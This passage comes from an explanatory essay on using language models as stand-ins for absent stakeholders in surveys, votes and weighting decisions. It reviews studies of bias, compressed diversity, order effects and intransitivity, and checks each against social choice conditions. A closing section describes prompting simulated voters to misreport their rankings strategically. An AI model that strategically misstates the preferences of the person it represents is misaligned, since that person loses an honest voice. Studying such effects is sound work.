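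An organisation that copied this method would still have to find and interview everyone it wanted to represent, though it could then put later questions to the stand-ins. Another approach is to train a model on past survey answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe one such model that predicted missing answers well but did less well on questions that nobody had been asked before. Most questions about a new AI system would be of this second kind.

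Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study includes some of the best recent results. They used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work. They gave 47 language models eleven facts about each of 100 of these employees, such as age, education and position, and had the models answer as that person. They scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 by combining five comparisons with the human data, including how common each answer was, which answers went together and how groups differed.

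The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.813. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.886, which is below 1 because the comparison was with all 263. When the researchers used only the 100 people as the comparison, the best model reached 0.84, while other samples of 100 real employees averaged 0.79. With samples this small, the score cannot distinguish the best models from real people, partly because two of its five components vary a great deal even between real samples.

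The models also reproduced a real difference between groups. Changing a profile from non-manager to manager moved the typical model's answers by 0.47 of a human standard deviation, and the observed difference between real managers and non-managers was 0.46. Changing the profile's gender moved the answers very little, and real men and women hardly differed either.

A statistical method, a Gaussian copula, did as well as the best language model, with a score of 0.824. It generates random answers that match the frequencies and correlations in a human sample, here the 163 employees outside the test group. The copula therefore needs human answers to the same questions. The language models were given none, so they have an advantage when nobody has run the survey yet.

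### Which option a group prefers

A deployer often needs to know only which option a group likes best. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) tested how well simulated participants could predict this, using 29 design studies with 2,073 participants that organisations had run for their own purposes. In 78 tasks, people chose between versions of a screen, an illustration or a piece of text. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the same material and a description of the audience, and had it simulate the participants in batches of 20.

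GPT-4.1's most popular option matched the participants' in 53% of the tasks. The newer GPT-5.2's matched in 65%, although the improvement was not statistically significant. A team relying on GPT-5.2 would still have picked the wrong favourite about a third of the time. Detailed descriptions of the audience did not help. The distribution of GPT-4.1's choices differed significantly from the participants' in 44% of tasks with the descriptions and 46% without them.

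All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, the company whose platform supplied the human data, so they have an interest in the result. The data are also private, which makes the study hard to check. But the questions were real ones from many organisations, and the researchers did not write them to make a model fail.

Public comments on American regulations make it possible to compare stand-ins with real stakeholder groups. Federal agencies publish proposed rules, and companies, unions, campaigners and individuals can write in to object or suggest changes. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments and used 558 proceedings to test five language models. Each model read a proposal and wrote its own comments. Another language model then checked whether the claims in those comments matched those of real commenters.

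Without extra help, only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a claim that a person had made about the same proposal. When a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, Spangher and colleagues checked whether they agreed. GPT-5 agreed with industry 68% of the time and with labour unions 61% of the time. The gap was much wider for GPT-4o mini, which agreed with government commenters 68% of the time and with unions 38%. Four of the five models agreed least with unions.

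One reason is that the models wrote about different topics than the unions did. Three quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, compared with 6% of the models'. Telling the models to argue like labour advocates did not remove the gap. Spangher and colleagues report that other human commenters also side with unions comparatively rarely, but the models did so even less often.

The models also rarely opposed anything, which is more worrying for deployment decisions. About 30% of human claims opposed the proposal outright, compared with 5% of GPT-5 mini's. The model mostly suggested modifications. Kuric and colleagues likewise found that simulated participants never openly disliked all the designs on offer, though real ones sometimes did. If the city asked stand-ins whether to deploy the system at all, their approval would therefore be weak evidence that residents approved. DOCKET compares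 the models with people who commented on a rule, not with the whole public, so some of the gap may arise because opponents are more likely to comment.

### How much the members of a group differ

Stand-ins usually disagree with one another less than real people do. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, measured this with policy choices that 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults had made online. Each person had made 20 choices, each between two proposals. The researchers gave the same pairs of proposals to open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families, along with a person's age, sex and position on a left-right scale.

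The researchers then fitted a two-dimensional map to each set of choices, with a point for every person and every proposal. They aligned the human and simulated maps by matching the proposals, and compared how widely the people were scattered. The variance among the stand-ins was 0.4% to 6.2% of the variance among the people they represented in Chile, 8.6% to 10.5% in France and 2.5% to 4.3% in Brazil. At Chile's highest figure, 6.2%, the stand-ins' typical distance from the centre was a quarter of the human distance.

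The researchers repeated the fitting from 30 random starting points for each of nine combinations of country and model, and the stand-ins' variance was lower than the humans' every time. In Chile, they also tried three levels of randomness in the models' answers, and none brought the stand-ins' spread close to the humans'.

Part of the compression is mechanical, because a model with no randomness must treat two people of the same age, sex and political position identically whenever it sees the same pair of proposals. Richer descriptions would allow more variety. The study shows what to expect from an inexpensive method that many people would try first, but its largest model had about 32 billion parameters, so it can't show how the leading commercial models would do.

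The Lithuanian survey shows a subtler version of the problem. The average correlation between two questions was 0.22 among the 263 employees and 0.36 for the typical language model. A simulated employee who is positive about one thing is therefore more likely than a real one to be positive about others. In the city, a stand-in for a resident who supports the project might praise its cost, coverage and resilience, even if the real resident wants the coverage but objects to the cost.

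Stand-ins can also exaggerate disagreement, and how much they appear to disagree depends largely on the prompt. Kuric and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 if everyone picks the same design and 1 if the choices are evenly divided. The real participants averaged 0.86. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.93 when it simulated 20 people at once, so it made contests look closer than they were. When it simulated the same people one at a time, entropy fell to 0.28, and its choices differed significantly from the human ones in 91% of tasks.

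Adding randomness does not reliably make stand-ins' votes more like people's. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 vote on 24 urban projects that 180 students in Zurich had already voted on. They found a trade-off between how varied the models' votes were and how closely they resembled the students'. Both models are old, but the reason for the trade-off is general. Random variation does not produce disagreement on the same issues that people disagree about.

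These errors matter most for rules that protect minorities. In the opening example, two of the five residents care only about coverage. If every stand-in gives the average weights, no stand-in expresses that minority view, so a rule that reserves some influence for minorities can't protect those two residents.

### What one person will choose

In the Chilean part of the policy study, the models picked the same proposal as the person they represented between 51% and 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia also tested several predictors on the last two choices each person made. The main language models they tested were right 53% to 61% of the time. Always picking the proposal that was more popular in the earlier human choices was right 68% of the time, without using any information about the individual.

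More information about the person did not always improve the match. Adding people's political position to the prompt made it much easier to tell from a stand-in's choices whether it represented someone on the left or the right. But in all six comparisons for Chile, stand-ins agreed slightly less with the people they represented. The models seem to have relied on political position more than the people did.

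Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested how well 14 "decision models" could forecast each person's answers. These are a new class of language model that returns a probability for each point on a rating scale instead of text. The simplest baseline made the same prediction for everybody, using the answer frequencies of the 163 other employees. All 14 models did worse than this baseline, by 6% to 55%. Ordinary language models did worse still. On a smaller panel, the typical one was 57% worse, even after the researchers turned 20 repeated answers per person into a forecast.

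Most of the decision models' loss came from getting the group's answers wrong, not from mixing up individuals. The descriptions also severely limited accuracy. A regression on the same eleven facts, fitted to real employees, improved on the simple frequencies by only 1.0%. If facts such as age, job title and sector carry so little information about how someone answers, no model could do much better with them. This probably explains much of the advantage of agents built from interviews. But rich information doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. In the heart transplant study, language models given participants' own answers and explanations predicted no better than the fitted weights.

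Newer models have not clearly fixed this. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the overall scores of successive releases in ten product lines. In five lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and it scored higher by that margin in none. The eleven most recent models, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had a median score of 0.641, compared with 0.701 for the older ones. That difference could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that stand-ins improve automatically as models become more capable. Results are less discouraging on other tests, such as DOCKET, where GPT-5 treated unions and industry more evenly than the smaller models did.

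### The order of the options and the wording of the prompt

A person's preference between two proposals should not depend on which is printed first. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia swapped the order of the proposals, the models changed between 12% and 31% of their choices. Randomness was set to zero, so the changes were not due to chance. Repeating the questions in the same order would have produced the same answers and failed to reveal the effect of order.

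A small change in wording mattered about as much. The original prompt gave a person's political position as a bare number, without saying which end of the scale was left. When the researchers added that 1 meant extreme left and 10 extreme right, Qwen3-32B changed 28% of its choices in Chile. Before the change, the proposals that divided its left-wing and right-wing stand-ins tended not to be the ones that divided real Chileans, with a correlation of −0.44. Afterwards the correlation was 0.41.

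The clearer prompt barely improved the other levels, so a stand-in with recognisable politics can still be a poor guide to what people want. Averaged over both orders of the proposals, agreement with individual Chileans rose by only 4.2 percentage points. In the original order, the stand-ins' variance shrank further, from 6.2% to 1.6% of the human variance. In France and Brazil, the prompt made the model more sensitive to the order of the proposals.

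The order of options also affects people's choices. For example, candidates can gain votes by being listed first on a ballot. A consultation can vary the order from person to person so that much of the effect cancels out, and it is worth doing the same with stand-ins. This removes a bias towards the first position from the total, but it does not give the model a preference if it has none.

### Weights for comparing options

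The work closest to the city's problem uses language models to weight objectives. Memduhoğlu, Fulman and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as virtual experts?*, had six models and ten regional experts use AHP to weight 14 criteria for siting a solar power plant. Comparing every pair of 14 criteria takes 91 questions, so a good substitute would save experts a lot of time.

The best-configured models' weights had a correlation of 0.838 with the experts' consensus, close to the usual agreement between two experts. Prompts that told the model to act as a panel of experts worked best. The correlation is strong evidence that models can match a group's average, but the task was easier than the city's. Experts on solar sites are trying to answer the same technical question, and the models may have learned typical weights from published studies, whereas there are no such studies of what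 the residents of one district want.

The remaining errors were also systematic. The models gave too little weight to terrain and too much to connections with existing infrastructure. A sample of human answers could reveal these shared errors and help correct them.

In the city's case, an error shared by all the stand-ins can change the winner. Suppose the stand-ins for all three parties give coverage 0.1 too much weight and cost saving 0.1 too little. Across the nine weights, the correlation with the true ones is 0.89, which is higher than in the solar study. But with equal group weights, C now beats B by 0.623 to 0.603. The correlation measures how well the weights match overall, while the decision depends on whether the errors are larger than the winner's lead and which option they favor.

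Human-like reasons don't guarantee human-like decisions either. Han and colleagues had language models carry out the full AHP on the legal questions that their law students had answered. GPT-4o mini reached the students' final answer 80% of the time when it received all the instructions in one prompt, but only 61% of the time when it worked through the steps in a longer dialogue. However, a different language model judged the criteria from the dialogue to be the closest to the students' in 40 of 75 cases, compared with 13 for the single prompt. The models in this study were small or are now old. Legal questions also usually have a right answer, so a match shows skill more than shared preferences.

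#### Weights from simulated hospital staff

Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, examined weights for running hospitals. They asked whether the models' answers were stable enough to count as preferences, which is a weaker requirement than matching people's answers. They did not compare the models with people.

In the first experiment, the small model Qwen3.5-4B played three staff members at an outpatient clinic. It rated the importance of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and overtime on a scale from 1 to 9. The initial ratings made sense. When the description showed more overtime, the rating for overtime rose by 2.5 points on average. In all 12 checks, each role also gave more weight to its own objective than the other two roles did.

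The researchers then let the three stand-ins see one another's ratings and revise their own over three rounds. Afterwards, the expected difference between roles was clear in only 3 of the 12 checks and had reversed in 6. When the stand-ins also exchanged arguments, the difference was clear in 1 check and reversed in 3. The parties' distinct positions had largely disappeared, which an organisation might mistake for a negotiated compromise. Moving each rating part of the way towards the average by a formula kept the differences in the right direction in all 12 checks, as it must by construction.

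Discussion also requires a stand-in to act on its priorities, not just state them. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 24 sets of priorities and measured their preferences with standard economic tests. These measurements did not consistently predict what the models did in games where their own payoff conflicted with other players' payoffs or with the environment. A stand-in that does well on a questionnaire could therefore still negotiate poorly for the person it represents.

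#### When a fitted weight measures the order of the options

In Boresta and colleagues' second experiment, two Qwen3.5 models played a patient, a physician and an operations manager choosing between ways of running an emergency department. Each option had an average waiting time and weekly opening hours for a minor injuries unit. Longer opening hours meant shorter waits but used more resources. The models saw each pair they compared in both orders.

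The researchers fitted the choices with a model in which

log-odds of choosing the shorter wait = θ₁ × (time saved) − θ₂ × (extra opening hours) + γ × z,

where z is 1 if the configuration with the shorter wait comes first and −1 if it comes second. The weight on waiting time is θ₁/(θ₁ + θ₂), and γ measures the pull of the first position.

The choices depended largely on γ. Boresta and colleagues tested whether the outcomes also mattered by predicting choices on pairs they had not used for fitting. Adding the waiting times and opening hours to the order improved the predictions for only two of the six combinations of model and role. For the other four, the formula still produced a weight, but there was little evidence that the weight described a preference.

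An analyst who showed each pair only once could easily miss this order effect. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and the configuration with the shorter wait always comes first. The fitted weights would then match those of a patient who cares only about waiting time. If the analyst showed each pair in both orders, the model would choose each configuration once, and the analyst would see no preference between them.

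The uncertainty also affected decisions. In five of six cases, the researchers chose a different configuration when they picked the one that did best under the worst plausible weights rather than under the average weights.

### Votes on behalf of absent people

Some studies trace how the stand-ins' errors affect the joint decision. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) used data from three American presidential elections and a vote on public projects in the Swiss city of Aarau. They tested six language models, all now old, including GPT-3, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1, with some of them added in later versions of the paper. The models received facts about each voter, which for Aarau included the kinds of project they favoured.

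In the American elections, which had two candidates, models given some information about voters' politics matched individual votes 84.5% of the time. In Aarau, the match was only 5.7%, measured by comparing how each voter and stand-in ordered pairs of projects. Choosing between two parties is much easier to predict than voting in Aarau, where the ballot had 33 projects and voters could divide ten points among them (Pournaras, 2025, *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*).

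The models' votes also depended on the kind of ballot. Majumdar and colleagues had the same stand-ins pick one project, approve several or distribute points. Human voters' preferences agreed across these formats 97% of the time, while GPT-4o mini's agreed 74% of the time. Yang and colleagues had earlier found in the Zurich experiment that both the voting method and the order of the project list affected the models' votes. The models' collective result was also less diverse than the students'.

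Despite the poor match with individuals, the winning projects in Aarau were often the right ones. How often depended on the aggregation rule:

- The usual rule, called utilitarian greedy, funds the most popular project first, then the next, until the money runs out.
- The method of equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters. A project wins if its supporters can pay for it from their shares.

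The stand-ins' winners matched the human winners 69.9% of the time on average under equal shares and a similar proportional rule, which was 31.6% higher than under utilitarian greedy. Equal shares tends to elect more projects, which makes a match easier, but its result was still 22.8% higher when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

Majumdar and colleagues give a good explanation, which also weakens the result. Cheap projects need little support under equal shares. Aarau had 50,000 francs and 1,703 voters, or about 29 francs each, so 69 people (4% of the voters) who had spent nothing on other projects could pay for one that cost 2,000 francs. Such projects tend to win regardless of who votes. When the researchers removed 80% of the voters without replacing them, equal shares still elected 84% of the original winners.

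Proportional rules are therefore less affected by stand-ins' errors partly because they are less affected by votes in general. A rule that funded the same projects every year would be immune to bad stand-ins, but that would not be a reason to use it. Proportional rules may well be better for other reasons, and using one is a sensible precaution if some ballots come from stand-ins. But the study does not show that stand-ins become more accurate under such a rule, and the rule does not help when the city can choose only one configuration.

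#### Replacing people who stay at home

The researchers also tested whether stand-ins could make up for low turnout. They identified voters in Aarau with low political engagement, weak digital skills or little trust in institutions. They removed these people's votes, had a language model vote in their place, and checked whether this moved the result back towards the original.

Stand-ins recovered more of the match lost to missing voters when they replaced people with low engagement than when they replaced randomly chosen voters. The difference was up to 50% when 94 of 126 voters were replaced. Recovery was about 7% better under the proportional rules than under utilitarian greedy. The stand-ins mostly restored popular projects that had lost their place because their supporters were missing.

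The comparison was possible only because these people had voted. People who stayed at home may want different things, even if they resemble the low-engagement voters in a survey. The stand-ins also depended on what people had told the researchers. Leaving out their stated preferences about projects reduced the match by 18.1%, more than leaving out any other kind of information. A model would have much less information about someone who neither voted nor answered the survey.

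## Social choice conditions that stand-ins can violate

An aggregation rule can meet a social choice condition for the answers it receives while the whole procedure fails the same condition for the people behind those answers. The whole procedure is the path from people's real preferences through the stand-ins' answers and the aggregation rule to the decision. In symbols,

decision = F( s₁(P₁), s₂(P₂), …, sₙ(Pₙ) ),

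where Pᵢ stands for person i's real preferences, sᵢ for the step that turns them into a stand-in's answers, and F for the aggregation rule. Arrow's conditions are requirements on F. A proof that F meets them holds for any answers, including wrong ones, and leaves the s steps untouched. This follows from the definitions alone, so experiments are useful only for finding out how often real stand-ins cause such failures.

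### One wrong stand-in in the city

Suppose the operators and the regulator give their own answers, and a language model stands in for the residents. The residents' real weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, but the model uses 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| Respondent | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.39 | A, B, C |
| Residents' stand-in | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.53 | B, A, C |
| Regulator | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.57 | B, C, A |
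| Equal-weight average | 0.603 | 0.590 | 0.497 | A, B, C |

A now wins instead of B, although the residents like A least. This happens because the stand-in's score for A is 0.17 too high, while its score for B is almost right. The stand-in still ranked B first, so checking its favourite option would not have revealed the problem.

With the same wrong answers, majority comparison still chooses B, and so does the Borda count, by 5 points to A's 3, but the product of the three scores chooses A, by 0.214 to 0.205.

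When the stand-ins for the five residents all gave the average weights, the weighted sum produced the right result and the vote produced the wrong one. This one case doesn't show that the weighted sum is better in general, because which rule still produces the right result depends on the kind of error in the stand-ins.

*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about which voting rules are likely to give the same result on predicted preferences as on real ones when the prediction errors are random. The researchers were building a system for a non-profit that must decide which organisation gets each food donation. Donors, recipients, volunteers and employees each answered about 100 pairwise comparisons, and a model of each person then voted on new donations. The models predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly.

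Kahng and colleagues assume that a predicted ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor for each pair of options it puts in the wrong order. Predictions therefore swap options that a person ranks next to each other more often than options ranked far apart. Under this assumption, if one option leads another by a wide enough margin in the Borda count, the chance that the predictions reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Rules that follow majority comparisons have no such guarantee.

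Suppose 55% of a large population ranks A over B over C, and the other 45% ranks B over C over A. Suppose also that the stand-ins order neighbouring options correctly 80% of the time and options two places apart correctly 91% of the time.

| | Real preferences | Expected from stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 55% | 48% |
| Prefer A to C | 55% | 59% |
| Prefer B to C | 100% | 80% |
| Majority ranking | A, B, C | B, A, C |
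| Borda ranking | B, A, C | B, A, C |

Stand-ins for A's supporters often swap A and B, because those supporters rank B just below A, while stand-ins for B's supporters rarely do, because B's supporters rank A last. As a result, A loses its majority, and consulting more people makes the wrong result more certain. The Borda ranking doesn't change. But the theorem requires errors to be independent across voters, and a single model that simulates every voter is likely to repeat its mistakes.

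Jarrett and colleagues, who define a good stand-in by the outcomes it leads to, also tested the whole procedure. Groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom had written opinions on a political question, criticised a consensus statement drafted by a language model, and received a revised statement. The researchers replaced either one person's critique or the whole group's with critiques from stand-ins, then had another model compare the new revised statements with the originals. With the weakest stand-ins, the new statements fell 13% short of the best possible result when one person was replaced and 30% short when everyone was. The drafting model tended to disregard critiques that differed from the rest, so a single stand-in's errors had less effect. A trial that replaces one party at a time can therefore miss a failure that appears when all are replaced. The models are old and no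 person judged the final statements, but the design is easy to copy.

### Unanimity

Unanimity, as in Arrow's theorem, means that the joint ranking follows any strict preference that everyone shares.

Suppose the city consults only the residents and the regulator. Both prefer B to A, the residents by 0.60 to 0.40 and the regulator by 0.61 to 0.53. A language model answers for both and gives each the weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Each stand-in scores A at 0.64, B at 0.58 and C at 0.46. The rule receives two identical rankings with A on top and chooses A, even though the residents and the regulator unanimously prefer B to A.

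A better rule can't prevent this. Any rule that meets the condition must follow the unanimous answers and choose A here, so the procedure as a whole fails the condition.

Under a weighted sum, one bad stand-in can be enough to make A win. If the regulator answers for itself but the residents' stand-in uses the operators' weights, A's total score is 1.24 and B's is 1.18.

A direct test uses a sample of real people. The analyst finds the pairs of options that everyone in a group ranks the same way, runs the procedure with stand-ins, and counts how many of those pairs it reverses. Groups with conflicting interests may agree on few pairs, but the analyst can create more by adding an option that is worse than B on every objective, such as one scoring 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Anyone with positive weights prefers B to that option. This version of the test needs no human answers, but it catches only gross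 mistakes. The two stand-ins above would pass it because their weights are coherent, even though no real person holds them.

### Equal treatment of people

Anonymity requires the result to depend on which preferences people hold, not on who holds them. If the operators and the residents traded preferences, an equal-weight sum of their real scores would not change.

A procedure fails this condition if its stand-ins represent one group more accurately than another. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, describe a stand-in's expected answer as a mixture:

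answer = λ × (the person's preference) + (1 − λ) × (the model's default).

The share λ grows as the person gives the model more information. Chen and colleagues apply the formula to a single-number preference, but it also works for objective weights. In the city, the stand-in's weights could be one third of the residents' real weights plus two thirds of the default weights of 0.5, 0.15 and 0.35.

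Suppose the operators and the residents swap preferences. The operators still state their own preferences, and the residents' stand-in still gives only a third of the weight to what the residents want.

| Real preferences | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators want savings, residents want coverage | 0.603 | 0.590 | 0.497 | A |
| Operators want coverage, residents want savings | 0.534 | 0.597 | 0.566 | B |

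Both cases involve the same three sets of preferences. A demand for coverage can stop A if it comes from the operators, but not if it comes from the residents. In the original arrangement, B wins only if the residents' stand-in gives more than about 48% of the weight to the residents' own priorities.

Adding more stand-ins does not correct an error that a whole group shares. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) reports that aggregation absorbs random inconsistencies in individual simulated votes, but systematic errors within a demographic group persist and distort that group's share of the vote. Majumdar and colleagues found some evidence of which voters are harder to represent. In the Aarau data, support for projects for elderly people was associated with worse matches between voters and stand-ins, and support for projects for families with better ones.

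Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity is always desirable, since an AI system can affect some parties more than others and the more affected parties may deserve more weight. Unequal accuracy among stand-ins differs from deliberate weighting because nobody decided on it, and it can cancel a weight that the city chose and published.

Because people can't swap preferences for a test, an analyst can instead compare the stand-ins of residents and operators' employees who gave the same real answers. If the stand-ins differ systematically, the group label is affecting the result. A simpler check is to keep a written statement of priorities the same and change only the description of its author. This measures the label's effect but misses errors caused by having less information about one group.

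### Equal treatment of options

Stand-ins can satisfy anonymity and still favor one person over another. Suppose one person wants a setting of 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, another wants 9, and the group takes the average, 5. Now suppose each person is replaced by a stand-in that answers with the average of that person's preference and the model's default, which is 2. The stand-ins answer 1.5 and 5.5, so the group gets 3.5. Anonymity holds because the result would be the same if the two people traded preferences. But compared with taking part directly, the person who wanted 9 is much worse off and the person who wanted 1 is better off. Chen and colleagues show that stand-ins can help one person at another's expense in their model, although they never reduce the group's total loss, measured by squared distance.

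This procedure is biased towards one part of the scale. For a list of separate options, the corresponding condition is neutrality, which requires that if two options trade places in everyone's preferences, they also trade places in the result.

The order of the options can break neutrality even if the model has no default opinion. Suppose the regulator's stand-in has the regulator's scores, but picks whichever option the prompt lists first when two scores are less than 0.10 apart. The regulator's three scores are 0.53, 0.61 and 0.57, so every pair is that close. The operators want A and the residents want C, which makes the regulator's vote decisive under majority comparison, so the option listed first wins.

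| Order in the prompt | Stand-in's ranking | Majority winner |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, B, C | A |
| B, C, A | B, C, A | B |
| C, B, A | C, B, A | C |

The earlier experiments with swapped proposals found large order effects of this kind. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that position bias emerges among nearly identical options, with severe cases in Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B. This is a problem because consultations often have to settle close calls.

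With three options, an analyst can test all six orders and several sets of neutral labels. If the winner changes with the order or the labels, the procedure has failed. Choosing the order at random would not help in this example, because it would make the city's decision a lottery with equal chances for A, B and C.

### Independence of other options

Under Arrow's independence condition, people's views of a third option cannot affect how the group ranks two others. Under a related condition, menu independence, adding or removing a third option cannot change that ranking. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* separates the two conditions and notes that Arrow assumed menu independence implicitly. It proves that when the choices include gambles, no rule can satisfy both conditions along with rationality, anonymity and a strong form of unanimity, so a violation is not always caused by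 the stand-ins.

Majority comparison is a good rule for isolating the stand-ins' contribution because each comparison involves only two options. Suppose a supplier offers the city a fourth configuration, D, that scores 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4. D is worse than A on every objective, so no stakeholder would choose it. But the regulator's stand-in is given all four configurations in one prompt, and D's presence changes its ranking of the original three from B, C, A to A, B, C. The operators also rank A first, so A replaces B as the winner, even though no stakeholder's real preferences among A, B and C have changed.

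People can also be drawn to an option when an inferior version of it is added, so a fair test compares stand-ins with people. Both groups rank A, B and C with and without D, and the analyst counts changes in how they order A, B and C. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that models violated independence in their own choices, and that the violations were largest in models with severe position bias. The study covers only individual choice, but if adding an option changes how a stand-in ranks the existing ones, the group's ranking can change too.

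Showing the stand-in each pair of options in a separate prompt prevents a third option from affecting the comparison. But the answers may then be inconsistent, with the stand-in choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.

### Transitivity

A transitive respondent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose the regulator's stand-in, asked about each pair separately, prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. From best to worst, the operators rank the options A, B, C and the residents rank them C, B, A. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

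The three parties' real preferences contain no such cycle, because B beats both A and C. With the cycle, whoever schedules the votes can choose the winner. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, C wins. If B faces C first, A wins, and if A faces C first, B wins.

One inconsistent answer might be a slip. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) developed a test of whether stand-ins produce more cycles than random mistakes would. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items on each of four topics, using four wordings and both orders. Two topics had factual answers, such as which city is larger. The other two were which joke is funnier and whom a runaway car should hit.

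Suppose a model had one ranking and added independent noise to it. If it picked X over Y 60% of the time and Y over Z 70% of the time, it would have to pick X over Z at least 70% of the time. Chawla and colleagues measured how far models' answers fell short of such minimums. In nearly every combination of model and topic, the shortfall was larger than noise could explain, and the violations remained significant when the wording and order stayed fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

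A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the answers better than one ranking did. If that is how a stand-in works, each answer may come from a different point of view, and averaging many answers gives the model's own mix of views, which need not match the stakeholder's. But the problem varies by model. A single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas, though not on the jokes.

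Scores have a similar problem. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models judge how much a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If a person would pay $300 for one item and $250 for another, receiving $50 should make them indifferent to exchanging the first for the second. The models' answers showed large and persistent departures from this rule, so no single utility function could reproduce them. In the city's case, a stand-in's scores could therefore depend on how the question is asked, even if each answer sounds reasonable.

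An organisation can count cycles in repeated comparisons before it fits any weights. It should examine each stand-in separately, because a majority vote can produce a cycle even when every individual is consistent. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove that any rule meeting Arrow's other conditions sometimes produces a cycle through every option, so that no option ranks first.

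### Monotonicity and participation

A procedure is monotonic if a winning option never loses because someone has come to like it more. Weighted sums have this property, but the option could still lose if a stand-in misreads the evidence of the person's new view.

Suppose the residents' stand-in starts with the right weights, and B wins. After a storm, the residents decide that resilience matters more. Their real weights become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which moves B from second place to first in their ranking. They write that the city should stop wasting money on lines that blow down. The model interprets this as concern about cost and changes its weights to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The total scores are now 1.88 for A and 1.76 for B, so the residents' shift toward B has caused B to lose.

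An analyst can test monotonicity by adding to a person's statement a sentence that clearly strengthens their support for the current winner, and asking that person to confirm the meaning. The winner should not change. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports near-perfect results for monotonicity, but it uses the term for choices between portfolios, so the result doesn't show that stand-ins would pass this test for votes.

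Participation similarly guarantees that a person never gets a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying away. Bachmann and colleagues consider this fundamental for any AI system that takes preferences as input. Some voting rules violate participation even with accurate ballots, though a weighted sum of real scores does not. Social choice theorists call this violation the no-show paradox.

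Taking part through a stand-in can leave a stakeholder with a worse result than staying out. If only the operators and the residents take part, B wins with 1.17 points to A's 1.11, which is the result the regulator wants. Suppose the regulator then agrees to a stand-in, but the model misclassifies the regulator as a utility company and uses the operators' weights. A now wins with 1.82 points to B's 1.74, so taking part has changed the result from the regulator's first choice to its last. Running the decision with and without each stand-in, and asking the real person which result they prefer, would expose this failure.

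People who already have a stand-in choose how much to tell it. In Chen and colleagues' model, giving information takes time, so people whose preferences are close to the stand-in's default give none. Two people whose preferences lie on opposite sides of the default compete by revealing more. If they lie on the same side, one may rely on the other to provide information. The model assumes that giving information is equally time-consuming for both people. If explaining their priorities takes residents more effort than it takes a company with a policy department, the residents' stand-in is likely to stay closer to the default.

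### Duplicated personas

A party can gain weight by sending several representatives, and creating another persona takes only seconds. If every stand-in has equal weight and the city adds a second one with the operators' preferences, A and B tie at 2.35 points. If the city adds a third, A wins by 3.06 to 2.92.

Adding copies of a stand-in should not change the result unless the copies represent additional people. In an election, identical ballots can rightly change the outcome if they come from additional voters. Computer scientists study a related requirement, called false-name-proofness, for online votes in which one person can open several accounts.

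Fixing each group's total weight in advance prevents copies from adding influence. The analyst can confirm this by duplicating every persona in one group and checking that the result stays the same. But fixed weights do not make the copies informative. If the errors of 200 stand-ins have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is about as precise as that of

200 / (1 + 199ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of only 0.1, that is fewer than ten. *CrowdLLM* (2025), which tries to make simulated populations more varied, describes a lack of diversity in the outputs of language models as a known problem. A report that "200 simulated residents" support a configuration could therefore contain little more information than a report on a handful of them.

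### Manipulation by whoever writes the prompt

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that voters can sometimes gain by lying under any non-dictatorial rule that picks one winner from three or more possible winners. Whether stand-ins lie can depend on the prompt. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) gives a simulated voter its true ranking, the other ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. One version of the prompt adds that honest voting is important for collective decisions. Another tells the model to act as an expert and find the ballot that gets it the best achievable winner.

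In the city's Borda count, an honest ballot from the residents gives B the win with 4 points. A strategic stand-in could instead submit C, A, B, which gives all three configurations 3 points. If the tie-breaking order favours C, the residents get their first choice. All the parties' stand-ins should at least have the same instruction on whether to vote honestly or strategically, because strategic stand-ins have an advantage over honest ones.

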